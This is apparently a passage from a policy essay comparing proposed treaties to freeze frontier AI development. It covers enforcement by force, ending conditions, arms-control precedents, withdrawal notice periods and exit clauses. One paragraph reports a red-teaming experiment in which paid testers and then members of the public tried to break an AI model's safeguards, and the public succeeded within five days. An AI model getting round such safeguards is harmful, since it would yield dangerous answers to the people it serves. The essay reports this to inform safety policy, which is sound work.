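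Scher and colleagues try to limit the threat of attack by writing rules for it into their treaty. A member would need credible evidence, would have to use proportionate means, and would explain publicly what it was attacking and under what conditions it would stop. The council would review the attack afterwards. The treaty bases the right to attack on the self-defence article of the United Nations Charter, which refers to an armed attack. A government whose data centre had just been destroyed would deny that a training run was an armed attack, and would point out that it had never signed the treaty.

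Iran is again their main precedent. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm, Stuxnet, to destroy many of its centrifuges around 2010, and both countries bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Sabotage evidently delayed the programme but had not ended it 15 years later. Iran could not strike back at the United States with anything like equal force, but China could, as could the United States if China attacked first. The threat of attack is therefore least believable between the two superpowers and most believable against a middle power outside the treaty that both want to stop. Withholding chips would often be enough to stop such a country.

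### How a freeze would end

Treaty designers have spent far less effort on how a freeze would end than on how to enforce it. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the freeze once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, experts agreed that the methods worked, and good controls existed against misuse. They think this could take decades, and argue that a treaty able to last that long is the prudent choice because leaders can shorten it if alignment turns out to be easy.

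Finke looked for better templates in eight treaty regimes. Each deals with what happens if one state wants to leave or a fixed term runs out. None sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once its purpose is achieved.

| Treaty | Planned length | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | about 14 years at least | ended after Japan gave notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later unlimited | in force; North Korea left |
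| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | unlimited | ended after the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | unlimited | in force; nobody has left |
| Ozone agreements (1985 and 1987) | unlimited | in force; nobody has left |
| START (1991) | 15 years | expired; its successor has expired too |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | unlimited | in force; the United States has left twice |
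| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | unlimited | in force; no nuclear state has joined |

An AI freeze would most resemble the naval treaty, the missile-defence treaty and START, in which rivals limited forces they valued. All three have ended, as has the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which was also meant to last indefinitely and which the United States left in 2019. The four treaties were in force for 13 to 31 years. Four cases are very few, and in two of them the rivals signed a successor or had stopped being rivals. But they suggest that a mutual freeze could delay AI by a decade or two, and that promising unlimited duration does little to make a freeze last longer.

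Finke recommends a five-year compute cap, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If governments could not agree on them, they could agree to extend the cap by two years or let it end. Finke took the idea from the ozone agreements, in which states first committed themselves to research and settled the binding measures later. For AI he would reverse the order, setting the limits first and the conditions for lifting them later.

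Writing those conditions would be the hard part, as an experiment he describes shows. Researchers built safeguards for an AI model and paid testers to break them. After 3,000 hours of work, no tester had obtained harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that required only the first test would have let development resume with safeguards that failed the second. Barnett made this point about any standard of proof, and Finke answers that the new organisation might at least learn what to ask for during five years of restrictions.

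A fixed end date also has drawbacks. Companies that expected the cap to end would prepare for that, and both they and people who wanted to keep the cap would lobby hardest as the renewal vote approached. Finke rates a time limit as easy to verify and well supported by precedent, but a poor measure of whether AI has become safe to develop.

### Notice periods and changed circumstances

Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice from a state that wanted to leave because extraordinary events endangered its interests, while Finke recommends four. The periods differ because the proposals deal differently with states outside the treaty. Finke assumes that signatories cannot keep chips from an outsider, and he would omit the exit clause if no outsider could compete. Scher and colleagues expect members to stop an outsider by sanctions or force, so no member should need to leave quickly.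 They would also make a departing state surrender its large chip clusters or disable them under supervision, and the remaining members could still attack it if it then began forbidden work.

Those terms would bind a middle-sized country, but it is hard to see who would enforce them on the United States or China, since a government that left the treaty would also remove the inspectors. North Korea has a far smaller economy than either country, and it has kept its nuclear programme through years of sanctions since it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

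A state might also leave under the rule on changed circumstances, Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is the main set of rules on how treaties work. Finke thinks an outsider catching up could trigger Article 62. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the state's consent, and the change must radically transform its remaining obligations. A freeze would be a much heavier burden on its members if it meant letting somebody else get ahead.

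The rule also applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, which weakens the argument. Negotiators of an AI freeze would think about outsiders from the start, and a text like the MIRI draft, which has articles on refusing them chips and stopping their projects, would be proof of that. Courts have also read the rule narrowly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to escape a dam treaty with Slovakia, although communism had fallen since the treaty was signed. A great power would not wait for a court's permission to leave, but a good legal excuse makes leaving easier, and a government that foresaw an outsider catching up could not easily use this one.

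### Exit clauses and the fear of permanence

Whether a treaty could turn into a permanent ban depends largely on what happens when the two governments disagree. Under the MIRI draft, both must agree to raise the cap, so the freeze continues as long as either prefers it and neither withdraws. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can immediately tighten the limits for up to thirty days, but has no similar power to loosen them. Under Finke's version, the cap ends if the governments disagree. Plan A sets the restart in advance, though the governments of 2040 could still postpone it.

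The MIRI draft gives people who fear a permanent freeze the most reason to worry. It deals fairly well with countries outside it and with released models for as long as both superpowers support it, and its research ban might hold back efficiency for decades. It would also create inspectors, officials and licensed companies with a stake in keeping the rules, as Barnett expected of any long pause. Washington or Beijing could still leave at any time, and no treaty of this kind between rivals has lasted much beyond thirty years, but that is little comfort to someone who is sixty now and may not live another thirty.

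Easier exits reduce this danger but create the opposite one. If each government knows the other can leave in four months, it will want its own laboratories ready to restart and will suspect that the other's are ready too. Because of the overhang built up during the freeze, the treaty might end in a race faster than the one it interrupted.

The two aims conflict more over how easily a country can leave than over inspection. A treaty that lapses after five years could allow inspections as intrusive as one with no end date, and effective verification would make both governments less nervous about renewing it. But even with strict inspection, a freeze with a short term would continue only if the two rivals kept agreeing to renew it. Germany turned its three-month moratorium into a phase-out on its own, whereas either government could end an AI freeze by not renewing the treaty.
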